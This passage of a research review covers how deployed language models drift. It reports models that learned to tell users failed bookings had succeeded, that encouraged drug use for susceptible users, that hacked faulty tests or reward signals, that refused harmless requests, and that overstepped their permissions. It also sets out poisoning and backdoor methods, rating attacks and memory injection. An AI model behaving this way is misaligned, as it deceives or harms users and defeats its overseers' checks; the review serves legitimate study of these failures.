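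Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from users, the reward model scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, whereas successful versions had win rates of 50 to 65 percent. On internal test conversations, its win rate was only 43.7 percent. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth barely changed. Training had raised the reward model's scores without raising users' real approval, whereas the argument about sycophancy concerns training that does raise real approval. Meta has since tried to keep the win rate below 65 percent, and the next three versions did better.

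Reward models also went out of date quickly. Meta retrained them whenever a new batch of annotators' choices arrived. The table gives the share of pairs in which a reward model picked the same answer as the annotators, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the static data, annotators judged answers in existing conversations, while for the interactive data they chatted with the character themselves.

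| Last batch in training | Static data: that batch | Static data: next batch | Interactive data: that batch | Interactive data: next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.608 | 0.503 |
| 18 October 2024 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.644 | 0.510 |
| 18 November 2024 | 0.725 | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.546 |

Within a month, the September reward model did no better than guessing on interactive data. Later reward models did at least about as well on the old batches as earlier ones, so annotators' new choices don't seem to conflict with their old ones. That looks more like covariate shift, where the kinds of conversation change, than a change in what annotators want. Part of the shift may come from the chat model, since each version writes new kinds of answers for annotators to compare. But Meta also added features such as image generation during this period, and a reward model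 may also learn the quirks of its latest batch.

Nie and colleagues found several biases in thumbs-up data:

- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and reward the final answer, so a model trained on their clicks would learn to ask less.
- They tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative clicks differs between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images, so a reward model can score an answer by recognising the type of conversation.
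- Predicted clicks depend too much on how satisfied the user was with earlier answers.

Meta therefore uses predicted clicks only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward.

Some drift was unrelated to user approval. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not be rewarded. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated earlier messages in the conversation. Meta's training process starts from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, so habits probably pass between versions mainly through conversation data of this kind.

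Nie and colleagues argue that a well-monitored loop corrects itself, but the corrections in their model did not come from the loop alone. In versions 5 and 6, the model wrongly refused more than 30 percent of harmless requests in internal conversations, but by version 15 the figure had settled at around 20 percent. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, then fell after Meta changed its guidelines for annotators and its mix of training data.

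Staff can correct only the problems they measure. The main measures Nie and colleagues list include refusals, preachy tone, length and formatting, but not agreement with users' false beliefs. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent across the versions. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, though more flattery could produce the same rise. A week of engagement data also cannot show whether the conversations were good for users.

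### Models that learn whom to please

Harm to a small group of users is even harder to measure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations, had another language model rate the answers as a user might, and trained the chat model to produce more answers like those rated highly. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot failed to book a ticket, but the user could not see the error.

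The model behaved well in nearly all scenarios at first, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged drug use and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Its behaviour became more extreme as training continued. This is the clearest demonstration that repeated training on approval can widen the gap. However, the researchers designed the ratings to reward bad behaviour, and no real people took part.

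The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what they had written about themselves, and gave them that encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one version, the susceptible users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect did not depend on those clues.

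An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and no harmful answers might appear in a test whose prompts lacked the right clues. Even models trained with only susceptible users often showed little change on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

The remedies the researchers tried also had limited success. Adding general safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy scenario. In the booking scenario, they used another model to filter out conversations with harmful answers. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to notice.

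How far this applies to deployed chatbots depends on whether some real users reward harmful answers and whether a model can recognise those users from their messages. The ratings of Claude suggest that some users do reward harmful answers. These users need not have bad intentions, though others press feedback buttons to try to corrupt a model.

### Better scores from changed users

A system can also raise its score by changing the people who use it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a news site that tries to predict clicks. It can improve its predictions by learning more about its readers or by making them more predictable. It might do the latter by driving away readers with unusual tastes, which is covariate shift, or by changing what each reader likes, which is concept shift. Krueger et al. use "auto-induced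 distributional shift" for any change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs.

Whether a learner exploits this opportunity depends on how developers train it. In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round, and its loss is the sum of the two squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average loss of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number every time reduces the average loss to about 1.25, because the learner can then predict the first number perfectly, and the worse prediction of the second adds only about 0.25.

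An ordinary learner never finds this trick, because each training step reduces only the current penalty, and this pulls the second prediction back to zero. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to use it hidden. They then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst ones with copies of the best, without changing the penalty or instructing the learners to influence anything. Learners that predicted more than 0.5 had lower penalties, so the procedure copied them and the trick spread.

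The researchers saw a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where recommending a topic increased readers' interest in it. Copying the best learners made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60 percent. To keep learners from benefiting from their own influence, the researchers moved each one between separate copies of the environment. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

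Companies that keep whichever version does best in an A/B test select in a similar way. If a version makes its users more dependent or easier to please within the test week, that can improve its result. The simulation does not show that this happens in practice, since its readers changed only because the researchers programmed them to. A company also compares far fewer versions than the simulations did.

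### Do users change too?

Chatbot users change over time. Voters on Chatbot Arena, for example, became stricter, which could make flattery less effective. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a more worrying change, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and so make a whole population confident of something false.

In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which the AI has formed from everyone's estimates. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns their inflated confidence and passes it on. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The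 group is certain to settle on a false value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Each pass through the loop multiplies borrowed confidence by the left side. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, this factor is 4, so early measurement errors soon become too entrenched for new measurements to correct. With both weights at 0.05, it is 0.25, and the group finds the truth.

Whether lock-in occurs depends partly on how the AI combines people's views. In the first example, it adds up their confidence as if each person's view were separate evidence. If it took an average instead, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the left side would be $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then require people to give the AI's stated confidence more than full weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a large number of users does not guarantee lock-in.

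The researchers looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a year of conversations on a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. After removing repetitive automated messages, they measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, mainly concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If newer models reinforce the ideas they have learned from people, variety should start to fall faster when the site switches to a new version. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches for which they had data.

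Their other results are mixed. Over the whole period, the main measure of variety fell for messages to GPT-4 but rose for messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for differences between them, all six measures of variety fell with new versions, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The measures overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate tests would be.

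Even a clear drop at a switch to a new version would not prove a feedback loop, because the new version differs from the old one in many ways and people may use it for different tasks. People could also ask about fewer topics without their beliefs becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they do not know why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised experiments, including one that researchers outside the AI companies could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

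## Manipulation through training data and user feedback

Some people rate answers in bad faith or plant false text on websites that developers collect training data from. If developers train on this data, it changes the model's weights, and the effect can remain even after someone deletes the planted text. Other forms of poisoning don't last as long. A single misleading input affects a model with fixed weights only while it is in the context, and poisoned notes or retrieved pages stop working once the operator removes them.

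Honest data can damage a model as much as deliberate manipulation. A thousand people who believe a myth can teach it to a model as effectively as a thousand people paid to spread it, but the believers will not try to get around a new filter. Loan applicants who game a model do adapt, but their goal is to get a loan, and any change in the model is a side effect.

An attacker may want to change a model's answers for everyone, for example to make it favour one brand. Or the attacker may want to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will see only normal answers.

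### The dilution argument

In a simple average, a few hostile contributors can do little harm among many honest ones. If 1,000 people give a product five stars and 250 attackers give it one, the average is 4.2. With a million honest ratings and the same 250 attackers, it is 4.999. This dilution is a common reason not to worry about poisoning, since it suggests that larger datasets should be safer.

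General damage to a language model follows the same logic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which they had corrupted a known share $\varepsilon$. They then measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, and found that approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

$C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For any positive $a$, adding clean data reduces the damage. If $a$ were 1, cutting the corrupted share by 90% would also cut the damage by 90%.

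Clean data cannot dilute an attack if they have no bearing on the behaviour the attacker wants. Suppose a trigger phrase appears only in 250 planted documents, and nonsense always follows it. Nonsense then follows every occurrence of the phrase, whether the rest of the collection holds a million documents or a billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained 72 models from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random text fragments. In the main comparison, the amount of clean text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

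The trigger made models of every size tested write gibberish when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent, which for the same model would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

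Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success.

However, these behaviours are narrow, and producing gibberish is especially simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The results do not show that 250 documents could give a commercial chatbot a complicated hidden behaviour.

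### When clean data strengthen a poison

Adding clean training data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but training a copy of a model on the model's outputs can transfer its behaviour to the copy. A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

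Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the original 5,000 lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training mostly links German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the German habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. When the clean and poisoned tasks are identical, the share of the habit that appears with the trigger is

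$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the model resists changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned lists and the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ rises from 3 percent with no clean lists to 76 percent with 100,000 clean lists.

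The effect requires clean data that closely resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. Clarke and colleagues also cite cases where dilution works, including one where poisoning less than about 5 percent of preference data failed to create a general backdoor. Dataset size alone is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the effect depends on what the clean examples contain.

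### From a web page to the weights

An attacker who plants text online also has to get it past the developers' filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in comments on public web pages would get through. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages they took from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use. They then replaced comments in stored copies with planted text, which remained after conversion to plain text in 71.9 percent of cases. Of the pages that still contained it, 5.5 percent passed a published set of filters.

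Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13 percent chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. But they posted nothing on real sites, where spam protection would block some attempts. Other developers' filters may also be stricter.

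They also trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, without any trigger. When 0.1 percent of the training text was planted, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After both were fine-tuned as chatbots on clean data, the figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 percent. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore remove much of a planted preference, at least in models of this size.

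Before fine-tuning, the amount of planted text seems to have mattered more than its share of the training data here too. A model with 65 million weights and a planted share of 0.01 percent was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens. A model with 709 million weights was trained on about 280,000, although its planted share was a tenth as large. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because larger models may learn more from each example.

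### Poisoning through ratings

Users who cannot add documents to the training data can still rate answers. They can approve only what the model writes, so an attacker must first get the model to produce a false claim some of the time. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025), a study from MIT and IBM, simulated such attacks on two models with 7 billion weights each. A typical run used 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public dataset.

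To find an upper bound, the researchers first inserted false answers directly into the training data and marked them as good, which an ordinary user cannot do. They then tested what ratings alone could achieve. Most runs used KTO, a method that learns from separate positive and negative ratings, and some used DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The table shows how often the trained model accepted false claims about imaginary animals:

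| Attacker's access | Training method | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts answers directly (upper bound) | KTO | 97% | 93% |
| Rates answers only, basic version | KTO | 51% | Little or no effect |
| Rates answers only, with the target question in the prompt | KTO | 65% | Little or no effect |
| Rates answers only | DPO | About 11% | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim 5 percent of the time on a test with two options, where random guessing would choose it 50 percent of the time. With KTO, an ordinary user's ratings raised the model's rate to about 50 percent, and clearly higher when the prompt included the target question. The results with DPO were much weaker, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

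A check of general ability would not have revealed the attack. On a short test of general knowledge, the model scored 63.2 percent before training, 62.9 percent after the upper-bound attack, and around 60 percent after the attacks through ratings.

False facts were much harder to plant in answers to open questions. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16 percent of the answers repeated the false claim. Teaching the model to write insecure code was easier. After 200 poisoned ratings, 60 percent of its programs contained a particular security flaw, perhaps because the model could already write such code and the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

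This set-up is very different from a commercial provider's process. One attacker supplied a tenth of the ratings, and nothing filtered them out. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, for less than an hour. Among a million ratings, 200 hostile ones would be 0.02 percent. Their number may matter more than their share, since 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose false financial news 73 percent of the time. But the model chose it 34 percent of the time even without poisoning, and the study did not test larger amounts of ordinary feedback. Providers may also give ratings a limited role, as Meta did when it used predicted clicks only to help select training examples.

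Some real feedback would be harmful to train on even if nobody meant to poison the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found users in chat logs who praised a model to encourage it to perform harmful tasks. They probably wanted help in that conversation rather than a change in the next version, but a developer who rewarded praised answers would still reinforce the model's harmful behaviour.

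Reward models can amplify the effect of poisoned data over several rounds of training. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned comparisons to two public datasets, equal to 1 to 5 percent of the original data. The comparisons favoured answers that praised or criticised a particular target, such as Coca-Cola. The reward models remained as accurate as before on ordinary comparisons, but they scored the planted kind of answer above a good ordinary one 80 to 95 percent of the time. The attack requires more access than a user has, because the attacker writes the answers.

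In each of three rounds, the language model wrote 32 answers to every prompt and then trained on the highest-scoring one. The planted opinion became more common over the rounds in 18 of 24 cases. In 10 of the 12 cases where the attacker wanted praise, at least 95 percent of the final answers contained it, often where it was irrelevant. Negative opinions were harder to plant.

### Slow exposure and sudden change

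A model can also absorb false data for a long time before its answers change. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, took models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and continued their pre-training on statements about 52 well-known facts. In different runs, between 10 and 100 percent of the statements were false. For each question $x$, the researchers compared the probabilities of the true answer $y^+$ and the false answer $y^-$:

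$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+\mid x) - \log p(y^-\mid x)$$

The model prefers the true answer when this difference is positive. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models ended up preferring the false answer on 5 to 9 percent of the questions. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the statements were false, and to over 55 percent when at least 90 percent were false. During training, preferences stayed level for long periods and then flipped abruptly.

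Part of the reason may be that a test which records only the preferred answer does not show how strongly the model prefers it. $\Delta LL$ can therefore fall steadily without being noticed until it crosses zero, much as a newsletter's rising spam score has no effect until it reaches the filter's threshold. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports such a hidden change in a small model trained on false statements about capital cities. For the facts the model still got right, the true answer's average lead in log-probability per token had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15.

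An operator who sees no change for eleven months as false text slowly accumulates in the training data therefore cannot assume that there will be none in the twelfth. But average accuracy over many facts can still decline smoothly if the model's answers about them become wrong at different times.

It is uncertain how often this would happen in practice. Churina and colleagues trained only on statements about the tested facts, whereas a normal update would contain mostly unrelated text. Their runs were also equally long, so a higher share of false statements meant more of them in total, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of the total number.

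### Defences and their costs

Developers can limit how much each contributor adds. With a cap of five ratings per account, the 200 hostile ratings in the MIT experiment would require 40 accounts. This makes an attack harder but will not stop someone who can easily create accounts. The cap also discards ratings from the most active honest users, some of whom may be experts. Checking identities would make the cap more effective but reduce users' privacy.

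Developers could also give less weight to sources that anyone can alter. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or marking down pages where people can post without logging in. Either rule would also discard useful contributions from honest people. The loss could be greatest in languages with little text online, which Graf and colleagues think attackers could saturate more easily.

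Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend training the reward model and the language model on data from different sources. In their tests, a reward model trained on clean data rarely picked planted answers until those answers made up most of the language model's output. However, this approach requires a second trustworthy set of human comparisons, which is expensive.

Looking for bad examples one by one is less promising. The poisoned comparisons in *Best-of-Venom* closely resembled clean ones, and the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used contained nothing suspicious. Even a trial run on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone would have made them look harmless.

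Developers can also compare new data and models with earlier versions. Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of a web page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier, although most new comments are probably honest. To compare models, a developer can ask the old and new versions the same questions, but this will not find a backdoor unless one of the questions contains the trigger.

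Direct tests of a model's knowledge can also miss the effects of false training data that contains no trigger. Tian and Rizoiu tested how a model's knowledge of capitals affected its decisions in a game, where a fixed rule turned its yes-or-no answers into a choice of city. In one experiment, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when tested directly. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the planted false one. Later training on true statements corrected the model's direct answers but not its decisions.

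Comparing an updated model with the old one can also make poisoning seem responsible for a loss that has another cause. After training on false statements about capital cities, one model with 9 billion weights scored 4.4 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge test than before. But it scored only 0.3 points lower than a copy that had received the same training with true capitals, so most of the loss came from the additional training itself. Training such a copy roughly doubles the computation needed for the update.

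### Known cases

Attackers try to poison classifiers that are in use. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) lists data poisoning as one of three main types of attack. According to Bursztein, the most common form was model skewing, in which attackers pollute the training data to shift the boundary between a classifier's categories.

The best-known chatbot case is Microsoft's Tay. Microsoft shut it down in 2016 after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts. Tay predates today's large language models, and it failed within hours rather than gradually.

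There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which outsiders changed a modern language model in production by poisoning its weights. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a backdoor can go unnoticed until someone uses the trigger, and a planted opinion may look just like one the model learned from honest but biased text.

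## Change through context, memory and retrieved pages

Changing what a deployed model reads is much easier than changing its weights. At time $t$, a fixed model with weights $\theta$ draws its answer from the distribution

$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x_t, h_t, m_t, d_t\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the question, $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $m_t$ is the set of notes loaded from stored memory, and $d_t$ is the set of documents retrieved for this question. The same question can get a different answer if any of the last three changes. How long the effect lasts depends on which one it is:

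| Channel | How long an effect lasts | Whom it reaches | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Usually until the conversation ends | One user or one task | Starting a new conversation |
| Retrieved pages | As long as searches return the page | Anyone whose question leads to the page | Deleting the page or excluding it from searches |
| Stored memory | Until someone deletes the note or newer notes crowd it out | Usually one user, or everyone who shares the memory | Deleting the note and any copies |

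An effect can also pass from one channel to another. If an assistant reads a web page and saves a note about it, the page can influence later sessions even after its owner takes it down.

### Agents that read their own output

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as e-mail or a search engine. The result of each step goes back into the context, so earlier outputs affect later ones. If the context also contains a score, the agent may learn to raise the score at the expense of the real goal. Pan and colleagues described such loops in 2024. Researchers call the result in-context reward hacking, and it requires no change to the weights. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent that makes its social media posts more toxic to get more engagement.

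An agent might write two versions of each post, one slightly angrier than the last post and one slightly milder, publish both, and start the next round from the one with more clicks. If each version differs from the last post by 1 point on a scale of anger and the angrier one wins 70 percent of the time, anger rises by an average of 0.4 points a round (0.7 − 0.3). After 50 rounds the posts are about 20 points angrier, although no single round made a noticeable difference. Clearing the context undoes this change, but it would not if the agent had been trained on the same clicks, because the change would then be in its weights.

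Such loops also occur in technical work. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from faulty tests of programs they had written, and found considerable reward hacking even in the latest models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that looked for defects. Its pass rate on a reasoning measure rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but its precision in identifying defects did not change, because only the wording had improved. If such an agent saves its revisions as instructions for later sessions, they remain after the context is cleared.

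### Agents that exceed their authorisation

Agents can also exceed their permissions simply because extra access looks useful. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, call this authorisation drift. In their example, a user asks for a follow-up e-mail. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The researchers built 648 simulated tasks and tested 13 models on them. Each task had a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that broke the rules.

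The most capable models completed at least 90 percent of the tasks but overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3 percent, but it completed just 27 percent of the tasks, so it had few chances to overstep. Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since 86 percent of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded within the rules.

These rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The benchmark includes only tasks on which at least two of eight trial runs overstepped, and the researchers describe it as a stress test. A person checked 20 of the tasks and found that only 14 could feasibly be completed by permitted means.

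To test whether the behaviour was due to chance, Cao and colleagues ran the tasks four times. Each model's overall rate varied little between runs, with a standard deviation below 2 percentage points. For the three models that overstepped most, a task that led to overstepping at least once did so in 83 to 86 percent of runs on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But every run started afresh, so the test shows that the behaviour is stable across runs, not that it grows over weeks of use.

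Agents' behaviour changes within a task. They mostly collected too much data in the first half, and more often went beyond the request or carried on for too long in the second. Operators could therefore see more violations when they assign longer tasks, even if the agent is the same. If an agent has an independent 5 percent chance of overstepping at each step, it will break the rules at least once in 23 percent of five-step tasks and 54 percent of fifteen-step tasks.

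The software around a model also affects its behaviour. One Qwen model overstepped in 61 percent of runs with plain tool use, but in only 8 percent with a framework that separates planning from execution. Much of this apparent improvement came from the model being less capable there. Among the runs that stayed within the rules, the share that completed the task fell from 94 to 23 percent.

### Propaganda in retrieved pages

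Outsiders can influence a chatbot by publishing pages for it to find. The best-known allegation concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concludes that the network targets AI models rather than human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

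NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumed the claim was true, and in a way designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34 percent repeated the false claim, 48 percent debunked it and 18 percent did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12 percent, linked to false stories on the network's sites.

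Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates a few weeks later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim. Eight percent cited a Pravda site, mostly while disputing the claim or calling it unverified, and four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

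Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the falsehood or tried to elicit it, while Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. But Alyukov and colleagues collected their 416 answers from only 13 questions, which makes them much less informative than answers to 416 different questions.

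Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of topics. Instead, all 34 citations came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims.

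This is good evidence of where the citations occur, but weaker evidence of intent. Anyone who invents an event creates a data void, because reliable newspapers rarely report that something did not happen. A network that publishes millions of articles can fill these voids without targeting them. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that disinformation can exploit data voids, so both explanations can be true. Neither audit shows that the network changed any model's weights, since a chatbot with web search can find and cite a page that was never in its training data.

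Later studies help to separate how often chatbots encounter such gaps from how they respond to them. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Less than 10 percent of answers agreed with the Kremlin's narrative even on the propaganda themes, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. By contrast, GDI, an organisation that studies disinformation, used only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). On these topics, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the sites' claims in about 70 percent of their answers.

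| Audit | Questions | Answers | Share that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 neutral questions, 10 of them narrow | 416 | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |
| GDI | Contested or false claims in data voids | 256 | 70–71% |

These results are compatible. If one question in 100 falls into a data void and 70 percent of the answers to such questions repeat a false claim, that adds only 0.7 percentage points to the overall rate. The models also didn't always endorse the false claims they repeated. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 48 percent, which is about 20 and 34 percent of all their answers in the test. Mistral also gave inconsistent answers when GDI asked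 it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, sometimes saying yes and sometimes saying it had found no evidence.

Data voids do not explain every citation of Russian sources. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined 18,263 AI answers about Latvia's 2026 election. Sources that hostile states own or influence were cited in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, and only 1 percent of them were to the Pravda network. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the answers were generally factual.

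The rate did not rise before the election, so the researchers mainly blame the way assistants select sources rather than a coordinated campaign. The overall rate can also change without any new propaganda. If the share of questions in Russian rises from 10 to 30 percent and the rest are in Latvian, the overall citation rate goes from 7 to 13 percent. This covariate shift would look like successful grooming to anyone who ignored the language of the questions.

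There is little evidence of a trend. NewsGuard's figure in July 2024 was 32 percent, almost the same as in March 2025, but for a different set of Russian falsehoods. In August 2026 NewsGuard tested chatbots again, with the US broadcaster NPR, on claims from China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots may have improved, but the change in claims could also explain the result.

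### False memories

A page that affects one answer can affect many if the assistant saves something from it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether outside documents could make an assistant store a false note about its user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand. The attacker could not see or edit the memory and took no part in later conversations. For such an attack to work, the assistant must save the note, load it in a later session and act on it:

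$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{saved})\times P(\text{loaded}\mid\text{saved})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{loaded})$$

When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of false notes about preferences or beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the six models, saved 64 percent. In later conversations on a related subject, a separate memory program loaded the note for Claude 91 percent of the time, and Claude then acted on it in 69 percent of tests. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 40 percent chance that a false note is saved, loaded and acted on. Claude saved only 6.5 percent of notes meant to change how an agent uses its tools, and the same calculation for those notes gives less than 4 percent.

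Across the six models, the combined success rate on related subjects was 41 to 74 percent for conversations and 3 to 66 percent for agents' actions. On unrelated subjects it was never more than 5 percent, so a general test would probably miss a false note. The researchers also tried some attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, which saved the false note in 22 to 24 of 25 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked, so these results show that the products were vulnerable but not how often a typical attack would succeed.

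Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed the effects for longer in *MemoryDojo*. They inserted one false instruction into a document or message that an agent read, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks using one of five memory systems. When the agent worked in a single field, such as banking, the instruction changed its behaviour at least once in 15 to 46 percent of the task sequences, depending on the memory system. After the researchers refined the instruction's wording for each system, the range rose to 30 to 71 percent.

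The instruction could also spread, because an agent that followed it might save a record of what it had done, and that record could lead it to do the same again. Deleting the original note would not have removed these records. In the tests with unrefined wording, they were present in 18 to 40 percent of the later sessions that loaded the false information.

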